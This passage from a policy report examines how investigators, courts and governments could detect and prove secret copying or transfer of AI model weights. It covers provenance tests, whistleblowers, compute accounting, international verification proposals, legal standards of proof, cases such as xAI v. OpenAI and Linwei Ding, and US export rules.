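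Marks are much less useful if the developer's own leaders give the model away, because they can choose an unmarked copy. It is also unclear how well 20 different marks would survive months of further training by 20 different recipients. Kuditipudi et al. and Qiu et al. discuss using marks to protect one model, not to trace individual copies.

### Copied weights or copied answers

A distilled model contains none of the source's weights, but it picks up the source's choice of words and probably some of its mistakes, so it may resemble the source in the ways these tests measure. Investigators need to distinguish it from a copy because distillation requires only an account that can query the source, not access to the weight file.

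Even the exact p-value from the training-order test doesn't settle the question. The test checks whether the suspect is independent of the source's training run, and a distilled model is not independent because it learned from text that the run helped to produce. Kuditipudi and colleagues showed that such text can carry traces of the training order. They used versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that differed in the order of their final training data, and checked which version made a piece of text most probable. With 640 tokens of text, the median p-value was 0.0014. It is unknown whether a distilled model would pick up enough of these traces for the test to flag it.

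The studies report little on how to distinguish a model that inherited the source's weights from one that only learned from its answers. Zhang and colleagues included several models labelled "distillation", but these started from the source's own weights and were then trained on another model's answers. For example, the researchers count a Mistral model trained on a DeepSeek model's answers as related to Mistral. A high score for that pair shows that inherited weights can remain recognisable after distillation from another model, but not whether Stemma would wrongly flag a model that started from random weights and learned only from the source's answers.

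Nikolić and colleagues came a little closer. Their list of separately pretrained models includes DistilGPT2, a small model that Hugging Face distilled from OpenAI's GPT-2, but they don't give a separate result for that pair.

Until somebody runs a proper test, an investigator should treat matching answers as evidence that the suspect depends on the source in some way, not as proof that it contains the source's weights. A few other checks could help:

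- A secret string is good evidence of copied weights. A distiller wouldn't know the prompt that produces it, so the distilled model would have no opportunity to learn it. A pattern that runs through all of the source's answers is less helpful, because a distilled model might learn that too.
- The source's account records may show a large distillation campaign. If they don't, the distiller might still have used a reseller or bought a collection of answers.
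- The investigator can try prompts that nobody would bother to distil, such as nonsense or obscure trivia. A copy should resemble the source there as well, while a distilled model might resemble it mainly on the subjects it was trained on. This is plausible, but the studies didn't test it.

A service whose answers match the source's might also have no copy of the model. It might be secretly forwarding its customers' prompts to the source, as Anthropic alleged that Moonshot did with some Kimi users. The owner can check for this with the same unique-phrase test that exposes resellers' accounts. If the phrase doesn't appear in the owner's logs and the answers still match, the next step is to seek access to the suspect's weights.

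The owner cannot query a model that its holder keeps private. If some of the model's output became public, the owner could try the text-only version of the training-order test. But in experiments with very small models, that version stopped working after further training on just 1% as many documents as the original training used. It would be unlikely to work on a model that a government laboratory has adapted for its own use.

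## Using witnesses, computing records and intelligence when the model stays hidden

If a firm or state receives a model's weights and uses them only in private, outsiders have no file to compare and no service to query. They can still look for people who know about the transfer, chips whose use is unexplained, and any evidence intelligence agencies can collect. These methods are better at detecting secret training projects than secret copies, because receiving a finished model takes far fewer people and chips than training one.

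### People who know about it

Anyone who helps transfer the model or get it running could become a witness. Somebody has to copy the file or carry the drive, and the recipient then needs engineers to get the model running. Those engineers will see file names, settings and perhaps code written by another company.

The chance that someone reports the secret depends heavily on how many people know it. Suppose each person has a 0.5% chance per year of reporting it, whatever the others do. If 500 people know, which is plausible for a large training project, there is a 92% chance that at least one reports it within a year. If only 12 know, the chance is 6%, and a state could lower it further by choosing loyal people.

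Researchers who study how countries could verify AI agreements disagree about how much to expect from witnesses. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), catalogues 28 methods and judges that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the best ways to find covert projects. In an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective, and estimate that countries could have both working within a year.

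Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more doubtful in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They assume that whistleblowing can help in fairly open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not with militaries or secret government projects. They consider a scheme in which a state names a group of people who are sure to know about any violation. Each would regularly visit a neutral site alone and answer yes or no to whether a violation had occurred, and the site would combine the answers so that nobody could tell who had said yes. But the state could hide the project from the group, fill the group with loyalists, or threaten members' families.

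These doubts are convincing for a state's most secret work. The two views also conflict less than they seem to, since Scher is comparing whistleblowers with other methods that may work even worse against a covert project.

### Legal protection in 2026

A witness who speaks up can lose their job, face a lawsuit over trade secrets, or go to prison. Several laws reduce these risks for some people:

- The US Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Contractors have this immunity too, but it doesn't cover giving the secret to a journalist.
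- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. It protects only employees whose work involves managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so it may not help a storage engineer who notices the copy. An older California law protects employees more generally if they reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of law.
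- In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It extends to contractors and suppliers' staff, but it doesn't override national rules on classified information.

Most of these protections apply only to reports of a suspected breach of the law, so someone who reveals that a firm's leaders lawfully gave the model away may not be protected. They also do little for someone inside a secret state programme. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs of it to The Sunday Times. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison.

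Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also outlines ways to protect whistleblowers from state suppression. Scher models the rewards on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. A secret handover of weights might not lead to a fine, so a government would probably have to fund the reward itself.

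### Checking a witness's story

Witnesses can be wrong, and some lie. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the US government used his account to argue for the 2003 invasion. He later admitted that he had made it up.

An interviewer should question witnesses separately and ask for details that other evidence can confirm, such as the date of the copy, the room, the make of the drive and who else was there. Badge records, travel bookings and storage logs may support or contradict the answers. Two witnesses who heard the story from the same colleague count as one source. Scher also considers polygraphs, which the CIA and NSA require of their staff. Scientists haven't established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, so a bad result might justify another interview, but not much more.

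The most useful witnesses can bring back something testable. A witness at the recipient could compute a checksum of the weights file, a short code that would almost certainly differ for any other file, and the owner could compare it with the checksums of its own files. A match would be excellent evidence of an exact copy, provided the witness couldn't have got the code from the owner. If the recipient had compressed or retrained the model, the checksum wouldn't match, and a small sample of the weights or the model's answer to a secret prompt that the owner had implanted would be more useful.

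### Results without enough computing power

Training a large model takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. An investigator can compare this figure with the number of operations the developer's chips could have performed.

DeepSeek, for example, said it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each token and 2.664 million chip-hours. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 340 trillion per second on each chip, roughly a third of the chip's rated speed. Because this is an ordinary rate, the published figures are consistent with one another, but the calculation can't show whether they are true. Some American executives suspected DeepSeek of having far more chips than it admitted.

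Suppose a firm's known chips could have done only a tenth of the computation that a comparable model required. Copied weights would explain the gap, but there are other explanations.

| Other explanation | How to check it | Why doubt may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Better training methods | Ask the firm to repeat part of the training | The firm may refuse to reveal its methods |
| Distillation | Look for extraction campaigns or purchased answers | The data may have come through resellers |
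| Open weights | Compare the model with published ones | Requires access to the hidden model |
| Undeclared or rented chips | Check purchases, rentals and electricity use | Smuggled chips may leave few records |

Better methods could plausibly explain why a firm used so little computation. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. If new methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a firm could match a two-year-old model with about a ninth of the original computation. Using a tenth would therefore be unremarkable if the comparable model was two years old, but suspicious if it came out last month.

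The comparison also requires somebody to see what the hidden model can do. Scher notes that testing models for unexplained gains can't work if the whole project is secret, and that even with access it can only show a need for further investigation. Without access, analysts would have to infer the model's ability from its effects, such as a sudden run of skilled cyberattacks, though the attackers might have used an ordinary subscription to somebody else's model. Scher and Thiergart also suggest looking for signs that a country is earning much more from AI.

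### Chips without a declared model

Running a model takes much less hardware than training it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them could hold a 2-terabyte model, and four standard eight-chip servers would leave some working space. If the recipient compressed the weights to 4 bits per parameter, the model would fit in one server.

Satellites are unlikely to find so little hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. At the same ratio, a single eight-chip server would use about as much power as an electric shower, and 32 chips would use 32 kilowatts, about 1/300 of that threshold.

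Sales records can account for more chips but still leave large gaps. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. It attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. If all of those remaining chips had as much memory as an H100, they could run more than 100,000 copies of the 2-terabyte model.

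Finding unexplained chips doesn't prove that their owner has a copied model, because the owner might be running an open-weight model, training a small one or doing scientific simulations. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to distinguish these activities using power use and similar measurements if a state was trying to mislead the observer.

A recipient becomes easier to find as it uses the model more. One server may be enough for a small laboratory, but a state that wanted to run hundreds of copies as automated hackers or researchers might need a site large enough to see from space.

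### Interception and inspection

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages arranging a transfer, trace payments for rented chips, and recruit someone inside the project. They can also break into the recipient's network and copy the suspect weights so that they can be compared directly with the original. This comparison would probably be the strongest evidence any of these methods could produce, but the agency might refuse to publish it for fear of revealing how it got in.

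Harack and colleagues conclude that a state monitoring a rival without its cooperation may learn in broad terms what the rival is doing, such as investing in chips and power, but can't reliably tell what its computers are doing. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START protected this kind of monitoring by forbidding each side to interfere with it, but no comparable treaty covers AI.

An inspection could reveal more, but the host may have time to remove the evidence first. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, although Scher notes that no state has yet used this power. The host can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site. It could not remove all trace of a chemical plant in that time, but it could easily carry out a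 drive in a pocket or delete an encryption key.

Refusing to cooperate isn't proof of guilt either. Harack and colleagues point out that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors because he feared they would expose secrets about his regime's security. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no stockpiles of the weapons they were looking for.

### Weights in the proposals for international agreements

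Most proposals concentrate on chips and training. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) focuses on detecting unauthorised development and leaves unauthorised use to future work. Checks designed to find secret training would miss a state that runs a copied model without developing one itself.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has a similar gap. It would halt dangerous AI development and gather AI chips in monitored facilities, but people could still run existing models. Inspectors would therefore be likely to discover a secret copy only if it ran on monitored chips. Only one of the 28 measures in Scher's 2026 catalogue deals directly with the spread of weights. It relies on better company security, rules about releasing weights and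 companies' own policies, and Scher doesn't count it as verification in the traditional sense.

Harack and colleagues go into more detail. If one state openly transfers a finished model to another, they would have the recipient prove that it controls the staff, data centres and computer systems that could leak it. They also describe four tools for keeping track of models:

- keeping every copy in a small number of secure locations
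- a registry that lists each model's identifier, creator and test results
- "fingerprint attestation", in which hardware proves which model it has in memory
- a "tenancy ledger", a record of every model the hardware has loaded.

Fingerprint attestation could use surprise challenges that give the hardware perhaps 50 milliseconds to solve a problem requiring the declared model's weights. Loading those weights would take at least several seconds, so a machine running a different model would not answer in time. Harack and colleagues leave the design of such problems to future work.

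These tools cover only hardware and copies that the parties have declared. A registry that used exact checksums would also miss a stolen model that had been trained further, although hardware that ran only registered models would still block it.

Scher and Thiergart propose that weights never leave the data centre where the developer trained them. They rate this as moderately feasible and 1 to 5 years away. The security would have to withstand insiders working for the host country. Their more speculative idea is to keep one layer of the model in a monitored data centre, so that nobody could run the rest without it. But anyone running the rest would see that layer's inputs and outputs, and could try to train a replacement on them.

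*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to fingerprint all data that enters or leaves a group of AI chips. It does not cover how to check that the declared work follows the rules.

| Method | Ready now? | Use against a hidden copy |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Yes | Good if several people know and can speak safely |
| Interception, informants and financial records | Yes | Could reveal the transfer or obtain the file |
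| Satellite and power data | Yes, for large sites | Almost none against a few servers |
| Short-notice inspections | In the chemical weapons treaty, but not for AI | The host has time to hide or delete the file |
| Keeping weights in one data centre | 1 to 5 years away, by a 2024 estimate | Could prevent a new copy, but not find an old one |
| Fingerprint attestation and tenancy ledgers | Simple versions of attestation only | Works only on declared hardware |
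| Fingerprinting a cluster's data | Still in research | Might expose a copy leaving a monitored cluster |

### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, as possible guides for AI. One of the agency's main methods is material accounting. Inspectors take a site's opening stock of nuclear material, add what it received, subtract what it shipped, and compare the result with what they measure. If a store starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 15, it should hold 105. If the inspectors find only 97, 8 kilograms are missing, roughly the amount the agency considers enough for a bomb.

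A recount can reveal missing plutonium because removing it reduces the amount in the store. Copying a weights file leaves the original in place, so a recount would find nothing missing no matter how many copies existed.

Chips are a better equivalent of plutonium than model weights are. Harack and colleagues note that the more of a limited resource a state can account for, the less it can be using in secret. But the remainder can still matter. A state that accounted for 99.9% of a million H100s would leave 1,000 unaccounted for, enough to run 31 copies of the 2-terabyte model.

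Accounting for declared material has failed even for nuclear programmes. Before the 1991 Gulf War, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors checked the material Iraq had declared while its government ran a secret enrichment programme elsewhere. The agency later gained wider powers to request information and visit undeclared places. It also studies scientific publications for signs of undeclared work.

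Such checks for inconsistency carry over to AI much better than material accounting does. For example, a laboratory might declare that it runs only a 14-billion-parameter model, which takes up 28 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and fits on one H100. If inspectors found that each copy of the model occupied 32 chips, they could ask the laboratory what else was in memory and interview its engineers separately. The laboratory might have a good explanation, but that explanation would have to match its records and its staff's accounts.

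A state that has received nothing can open every declared site and make every declared employee available for interview, but it can't easily prove that it has no undeclared sites or employees.

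## How much proof is enough

Because innocence is so hard to prove, it matters a lot who has to prove what. The law usually puts the burden on the accuser, but the amount of proof required varies widely with the decision. The table lists six decisions roughly in order of how much proof they require, using US rules for all but the last.

| Decision | Standard | Who has to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending an account | Whatever the contract says, often a reasonable belief that the customer broke the terms | The provider, though in practice the customer has to appeal |
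| Opening an inquiry | An allegation is enough for a preliminary FBI investigation; a search warrant requires "probable cause", or a fair chance of finding evidence of a crime | The investigators |
| Imposing a trade restriction | "Reasonable cause to believe", with specific facts to support it | The government; the firm then has to ask for removal |
| Winning a civil claim | More likely than not | The claimant |
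| Convicting a person | Beyond reasonable doubt, on every element of the crime | The prosecution |
| Accusing a state | No fixed standard for a public statement; "fully conclusive" evidence for the gravest charges at the International Court of Justice | The accusing state |

"More likely than not" is the only standard of proof with an agreed number, a probability above 50%. Courts avoid putting a number on "beyond reasonable doubt", though US federal judges in a survey published in 1982 put it at about 90% on average.

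The trade restriction in the table is the Entity List, a US Commerce Department list of organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with certain goods and technology. A committee of officials can add a firm by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove it. The government can therefore cut a company off from American chips on less proof than a court would need to award damages against it. Fining someone for breaking the export rules is harder because the department has to prove that the violation more likely than not happened.

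Starting a civil claim takes less proof than winning one, but a US federal court will dismiss a complaint unless it alleges facts that make the claim plausible. A claimant normally has to get past this point before using discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents. In a case about copied weights, the documents and the suspect model are usually on the defendant's servers.

### Inferring copying from access and similarity

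Claimants seldom have a witness who saw the copying. In US copyright cases, they can prove copying by showing that the defendant had access to the original and that the two works share features that would be unlikely without copying. They then have to show that the defendant took something copyright protects. A striking enough similarity can make up for weak evidence of access. In the federal courts of California and nearby states, strong proof of access used to reduce the similarity a claimant had to show, but the appeals court for those states dropped that rule in 2020, in a dispute over Led Zeppelin's "Stairway to Heaven".

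Proof of independent development defeats an inference of copying. Someone who happens to write the same thing without copying hasn't infringed copyright, and US trade-secret law expressly permits people to work out a secret for themselves. An accused AI developer would therefore want to produce its training logs, bills for computing time and early versions of the model.

Trade-secret courts reason in much the same way. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an essay from the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, describes a case in which the software company Autodesk claimed that a rival's products had the same bugs and oddities as its own. The court let the case proceed, reasoning that such bugs could have come only from wholesale copying. The essay also describes a case in which the self-driving car company WeRide accused its former chief executive of founding a competitor, AllRide,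 with stolen code. AllRide publicly demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after an employee had left WeRide, and WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed it independently in that time. AllRide had also put its radar on the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did and most competitors didn't. The court granted a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains the defendant until trial.

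A firm that produces a strong model without the chips to train it invites the same inference as AllRide did. But AI companies release new capabilities constantly, as Beck Reed Riden points out in an essay, so a sudden improvement is less suspicious than in a slower field. Beck Reed Riden also argues that AI is a "black box". If developers can't explain how a model produces its answers, a claimant will struggle to show that a particular stolen file contributed to them.

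That is a serious problem for stolen source code or training methods, but less so for stolen weights. A test can match two models even if nobody understands how either works, though the owner would still have to show how the defendant got the file.

The owner also has to prove that it had a secret. In July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out a $40 million verdict for Comet, a maker of equipment for chip factories, whose engineers had allegedly taken thousands of documents to a rival. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Reverses $40 Million Trade Secret Verdict*, the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that the rival had to prove the information was easy to obtain lawfully, when federal law required Comet to prove that it was not. An owner should be able to prove this about a closed model's weights, but not about weights it has released publicly.

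China's rules are more favorable to claimants. Since 2019, an owner who offers preliminary evidence of access and substantial similarity can shift the burden to the accused firm, which then has to show that it didn't infringe.

### What xAI achieved without proof of use

xAI sued former engineer Xuechen Li on 28 August 2025. It alleged that he had uploaded confidential data to personal storage three days before resigning to join OpenAI, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of breach of contract, trade-secret misappropriation, fraud and violating California's computer-access law.

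On 2 September the court temporarily barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its confidential material, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer. According to Beck Reed Riden, Li stated in his filings that the FBI had searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, and that he was the subject of a criminal investigation. Evidence that he had copied files was enough for all of this, even though nobody had shown that anyone used them.

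xAI's case against OpenAI, which it filed that September, went much worse. The company said that eight employees had left for OpenAI in quick succession, and that Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had taken source code. Both had dealt with the same OpenAI recruiter over the encrypted messaging app Signal, and both had downloaded material while negotiating their new jobs. An amended complaint added that OpenAI had built xAI's methods into its own training systems.

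Judge Rita Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026 because xAI had given no facts to support the last claim. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026). Courts applying California law don't treat mere possession of a secret as misappropriation or assume that a new employee will inevitably use what he knows. Because xAI had already won an order keeping Li out of OpenAI, it couldn't plausibly argue that he had used its secrets there.

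xAI then asked for a six-month pause so that it could investigate. Lin refused in March, saying that it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). On 15 June she dismissed the case again, this time with prejudice, which means that xAI can't refile it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* says that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, or that he revealed secrets in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Asking a recruit about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft, Lin held, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

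The case ended before anyone could examine OpenAI's systems, so these rulings don't establish that OpenAI never used xAI's code. xAI couldn't get discovery without facts that it needed discovery to find. An owner who suspects that a rival has its weights may be able to avoid this problem by testing the rival's model, if it is public. A test that uses only the model's answers might be too weak to win at trial, but it could help make the complaint plausible.

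### The conviction of Linwei Ding

The criminal case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, relied heavily on file movements. Ding copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his Google laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, totaling about 14,000 pages, copied this way between spring 2022 and spring 2023, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The trade secrets in these documents concerned Google's AI chips and the software that runs its supercomputers, not model weights. Ding downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

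Other evidence suggested a motive. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding was founding an AI company in China, Zhisuan, while still working for Google, and he told potential investors he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors said an intern used his identification card to make it look as if he was at the office while he was in China promoting the company.

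On 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage also requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled before the trial that the foreign government didn't have to sponsor the theft, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors still had to prove Ding's intent or knowledge.

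They couldn't, because Ding had finished the uploads by spring 2023, and the evidence that he hoped to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September to December of that year. Prosecutors argued that the December download was part of the same crime. Chhabria replied that they hadn't presented it to the jury as a theft.

In June 2026 the judge refused to overturn Ding's theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). But in August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, and said the late-2023 evidence suggested only that Ding wanted to "make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

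Each espionage count had carried up to 15 years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day for the thefts. He said the standard range of zero to six months didn't fully reflect how serious they were, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Prosecutors can appeal the acquittal, but the Justice Department hadn't said whether it would when The Next Web published *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

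The upload records proved what Ding took and when, but not whom he took it for. Investigators who suspect that somebody copied weights for a state should look for messages, payments or meetings from before the copying. Evidence from six months later may prove only that the person found a buyer afterwards.

A conviction isn't guaranteed even when the defendant is state-owned. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes the Justice Department's first economic espionage prosecution of a Chinese state-owned enterprise, which it abandoned mid-trial. The case, over DuPont's process for making a white pigment, had lasted 15 years.

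### When the records have gone

Missing logs look suspicious, but US civil courts limit what a claimant can make of them. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies to lost electronic evidence only when three things are true:

- The party should have kept the evidence because a lawsuit had begun or was foreseeable.
- It didn't take reasonable steps to keep it.
- Nobody can restore the evidence or replace it from another source.

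If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order whatever is necessary to repair the harm, such as letting that side tell the jury about the loss. The judge must find that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, not just that it was careless, however seriously, before having the jury presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party or deciding the case against it.

WeRide eventually won this way. AllRide had let its email system keep deleting messages older than 90 days, even after the court's injunction, and its staff had moved to an app that could erase their conversations. In 2020 the judge ruled against AllRide without a trial.

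The rule helps much less with a well-planned secret transfer. A company that deletes its storage logs every 90 days hasn't broken the rule if it had no reason to expect a lawsuit. The rule also doesn't cover records that nobody made, so it doesn't reach executives who told their staff not to log the copy. Beck Reed Riden advises claimants to send a written preservation demand by the time they sue. In a weights case, that demand should name the storage logs, the training records and the early versions of the model. If any of these disappear afterwards, the defendant will find it much harder to claim the loss was routine.

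If a witness in a US civil case refuses to answer because the answer might incriminate them, the jury can often hold that against them, but a jury in a criminal case can't hold a defendant's silence against them.

### Accusing a state

A state can keep every witness and document within its own borders. The International Court of Justice dealt with this problem in *Corfu Channel* (1949), its first judgment on the merits of a case. In October 1946, two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain couldn't prove who had laid the mines.

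The court held that Albania's control of the waters didn't prove that it knew about the mines, and didn't shift the burden of proof to Albania. But that control had made it hard for Britain to get direct evidence, so the court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Those inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. The court relied mainly on the facts that Albania had kept a close watch on the channel and that its lookouts would have seen anyone laying the mines. It held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5.

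Britain had also made the more serious charge that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's help, and it produced a former Yugoslav naval officer who said he had seen mines being loaded. The court rejected the charge because such a serious accusation required more certainty. It also did not draw any conclusion against Britain for withholding naval orders on grounds of secrecy. A government that refuses to open an AI laboratory could make the same argument about secrecy.

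Under *Corfu Channel*, a victim state could build a case about weights from unexplained chips, access logs and witnesses. Proving that the government knew a copy was in its territory would be harder than proving the copy was there. Albania was watching a narrow stretch of water, whereas nobody can watch every drive in a country. Under the general rules of state responsibility, a government is normally responsible for a private firm's act only if it directed or controlled the act, or later adopted it as its own.

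Outside court, governments can make accusations without proving them. In 2015 a UN group of government experts recommended that states substantiate such accusations, but the recommendation isn't binding. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo about large-scale distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* names China in its headline, but the memo it describes accuses "mostly China-based actors". That is a much smaller claim, and account records like those behind the joint advisory's attributions could support it without proving anything about the Chinese government.

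UN sanctions panels, small groups of experts who investigate sanctions breaches for the Security Council, require more proof than a press release but less than a court judgment. They can't force anyone to testify. A Security Council working group recommended in 2006 that panels use authenticated documents and their own observations where possible, corroborate what they hear, and give the people they accuse a chance to reply. The group of experts on the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example, has required at least three independent and reliable sources for anything its members couldn't see for themselves.

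That would be a good rule for allegations about weights, but no UN panel appears to have a mandate to investigate them. Panels are also easy to shut down. The one on North Korea closed in 2024 after Russia vetoed its renewal.

### Standards written for AI

All the standards so far are general ones that courts and officials would have to adapt. Very few people have proposed standards specifically for AI, and there seems to be no accepted rule for how strong a match between two models must be before a provider, court or government acts on it. No court appears to have ruled on whether to admit a provenance test as evidence.

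In a US federal court, the test would probably have to satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party that calls an expert has to show that, more likely than not, the expert's method is reliable and was reliably applied. Judges often ask whether other researchers have tested and reviewed the method and whether it has a known error rate. The exact weight test from Zhu and colleagues should do fairly well on error rate, while a similarity score whose threshold came from a few model families would do worse.

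Qiu and colleagues offer their p-value to developers accused of copying, and they also describe provenance tools as a first screening, to be followed by more demanding checks by human experts. This is a sensible division of labour, but a court would need to understand what the p-value measures. The test starts by assuming that every candidate model is equally close to the suspect. A tiny p-value is evidence against that assumption, but not necessarily evidence of copying. The guarantee on the test's error rate also holds only as the number of prompts grows without bound, so the error rate is approximate for any real set of prompts.

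### Putting the evidence together

Investigators usually have several pieces of imperfect evidence, which they can combine using likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if the suspicion is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the suspicion is false. Multiplying the prior odds that the suspicion is true by this ratio gives the updated odds.

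Suppose that one of 100 firms has secretly received a closed model's weights, and nothing yet points to any of them. The odds that a particular firm has the copy are 1 to 99. The investigator then finds three things:

- The firm's model matches the original. A real copy would always match, but 2% of innocent firms would match too, perhaps because of a public ancestor that nobody has identified. The ratio is 1 / 0.02, or 50.
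- A storage log shows that an employee with ties to the firm read the whole weights file. Such a record would turn up in 50% of true cases and 10% of false ones, so the ratio is 5.
- A witness says that the firm has the file. This would happen in 20% of true cases and 5% of false ones, so the ratio is 4.

| Evidence so far | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Model match | 50 to 99 | 34% |
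| Match and access record | 250 to 99 | 72% |
| Match, access record and witness | 1,000 to 99 | 91% |

The match is the best evidence here, but on that evidence alone the firm is more likely innocent than guilty. Among 99 innocent firms, about two would also match. A smaller p-value wouldn't help, because these innocent matches aren't due to chance.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the firm has the copy. Suppose the witness is a colleague who became suspicious because she saw the same log entry. Her story adds nothing to the log, so her ratio falls from 4 to 1 and the probability drops from 91% to 72%. If she had also overheard part of a conversation about the transfer, a ratio of 2 might be fair, which gives 83%. If she is instead an administrator who could have forged the entry, both the log and her story depend on her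 honesty. If together they deserve a ratio of only 4, the probability is 67%.

A prosecutor made this mistake in *People v. Collins* (1968). He multiplied made-up probabilities for a robber's hair, a companion's beard, their car and other details, and told the jury that the chance of another couple matching was 1 in 12 million. The Supreme Court of California overturned the conviction, partly because the prosecutor had no evidence for the figures or for treating the details as independent.

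The starting odds matter just as much. If the investigator had picked the firm from 1,000 candidates instead of 100, the same three pieces of evidence would put the chance that it has the copy at only 50%. If the firm had started with a 10% chance of having the copy, the evidence would raise that to 99%. Nobody has measured how often witnesses are right about secret transfers of weights, so an investigator should try a range of figures and see whether the decision changes.

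A 91% probability that the firm has a copy is well above "more likely than not", and US intelligence analysts could call it "very likely", their official term for 80 to 95%. Convicting anyone at that probability would be risky, since about one in 11 such defendants would be innocent.

The 91% is only the probability that the firm has the weights. If there is a 60% chance that a government arranged the transfer, given that the firm has the weights, the probability that both are true is 0.91 × 0.6, or about 55%. An official who accused the government based on the 91% would be wrong almost half the time.

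## Which laws reach a transfer that left no paper

Investigators who can prove that weights were transferred still have to show that the transfer broke a law. Trade-secret law covers theft by outsiders and insiders, but not a transfer the owner made willingly. Export law can cover a willing transfer because it regulates the transfer itself, whether or not the owner agreed to it or anyone recorded it.

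### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the main US export rules. Under Part 734 of those rules, an export includes sending or taking an item out of the United States "in any manner". Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export". A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. BIS treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

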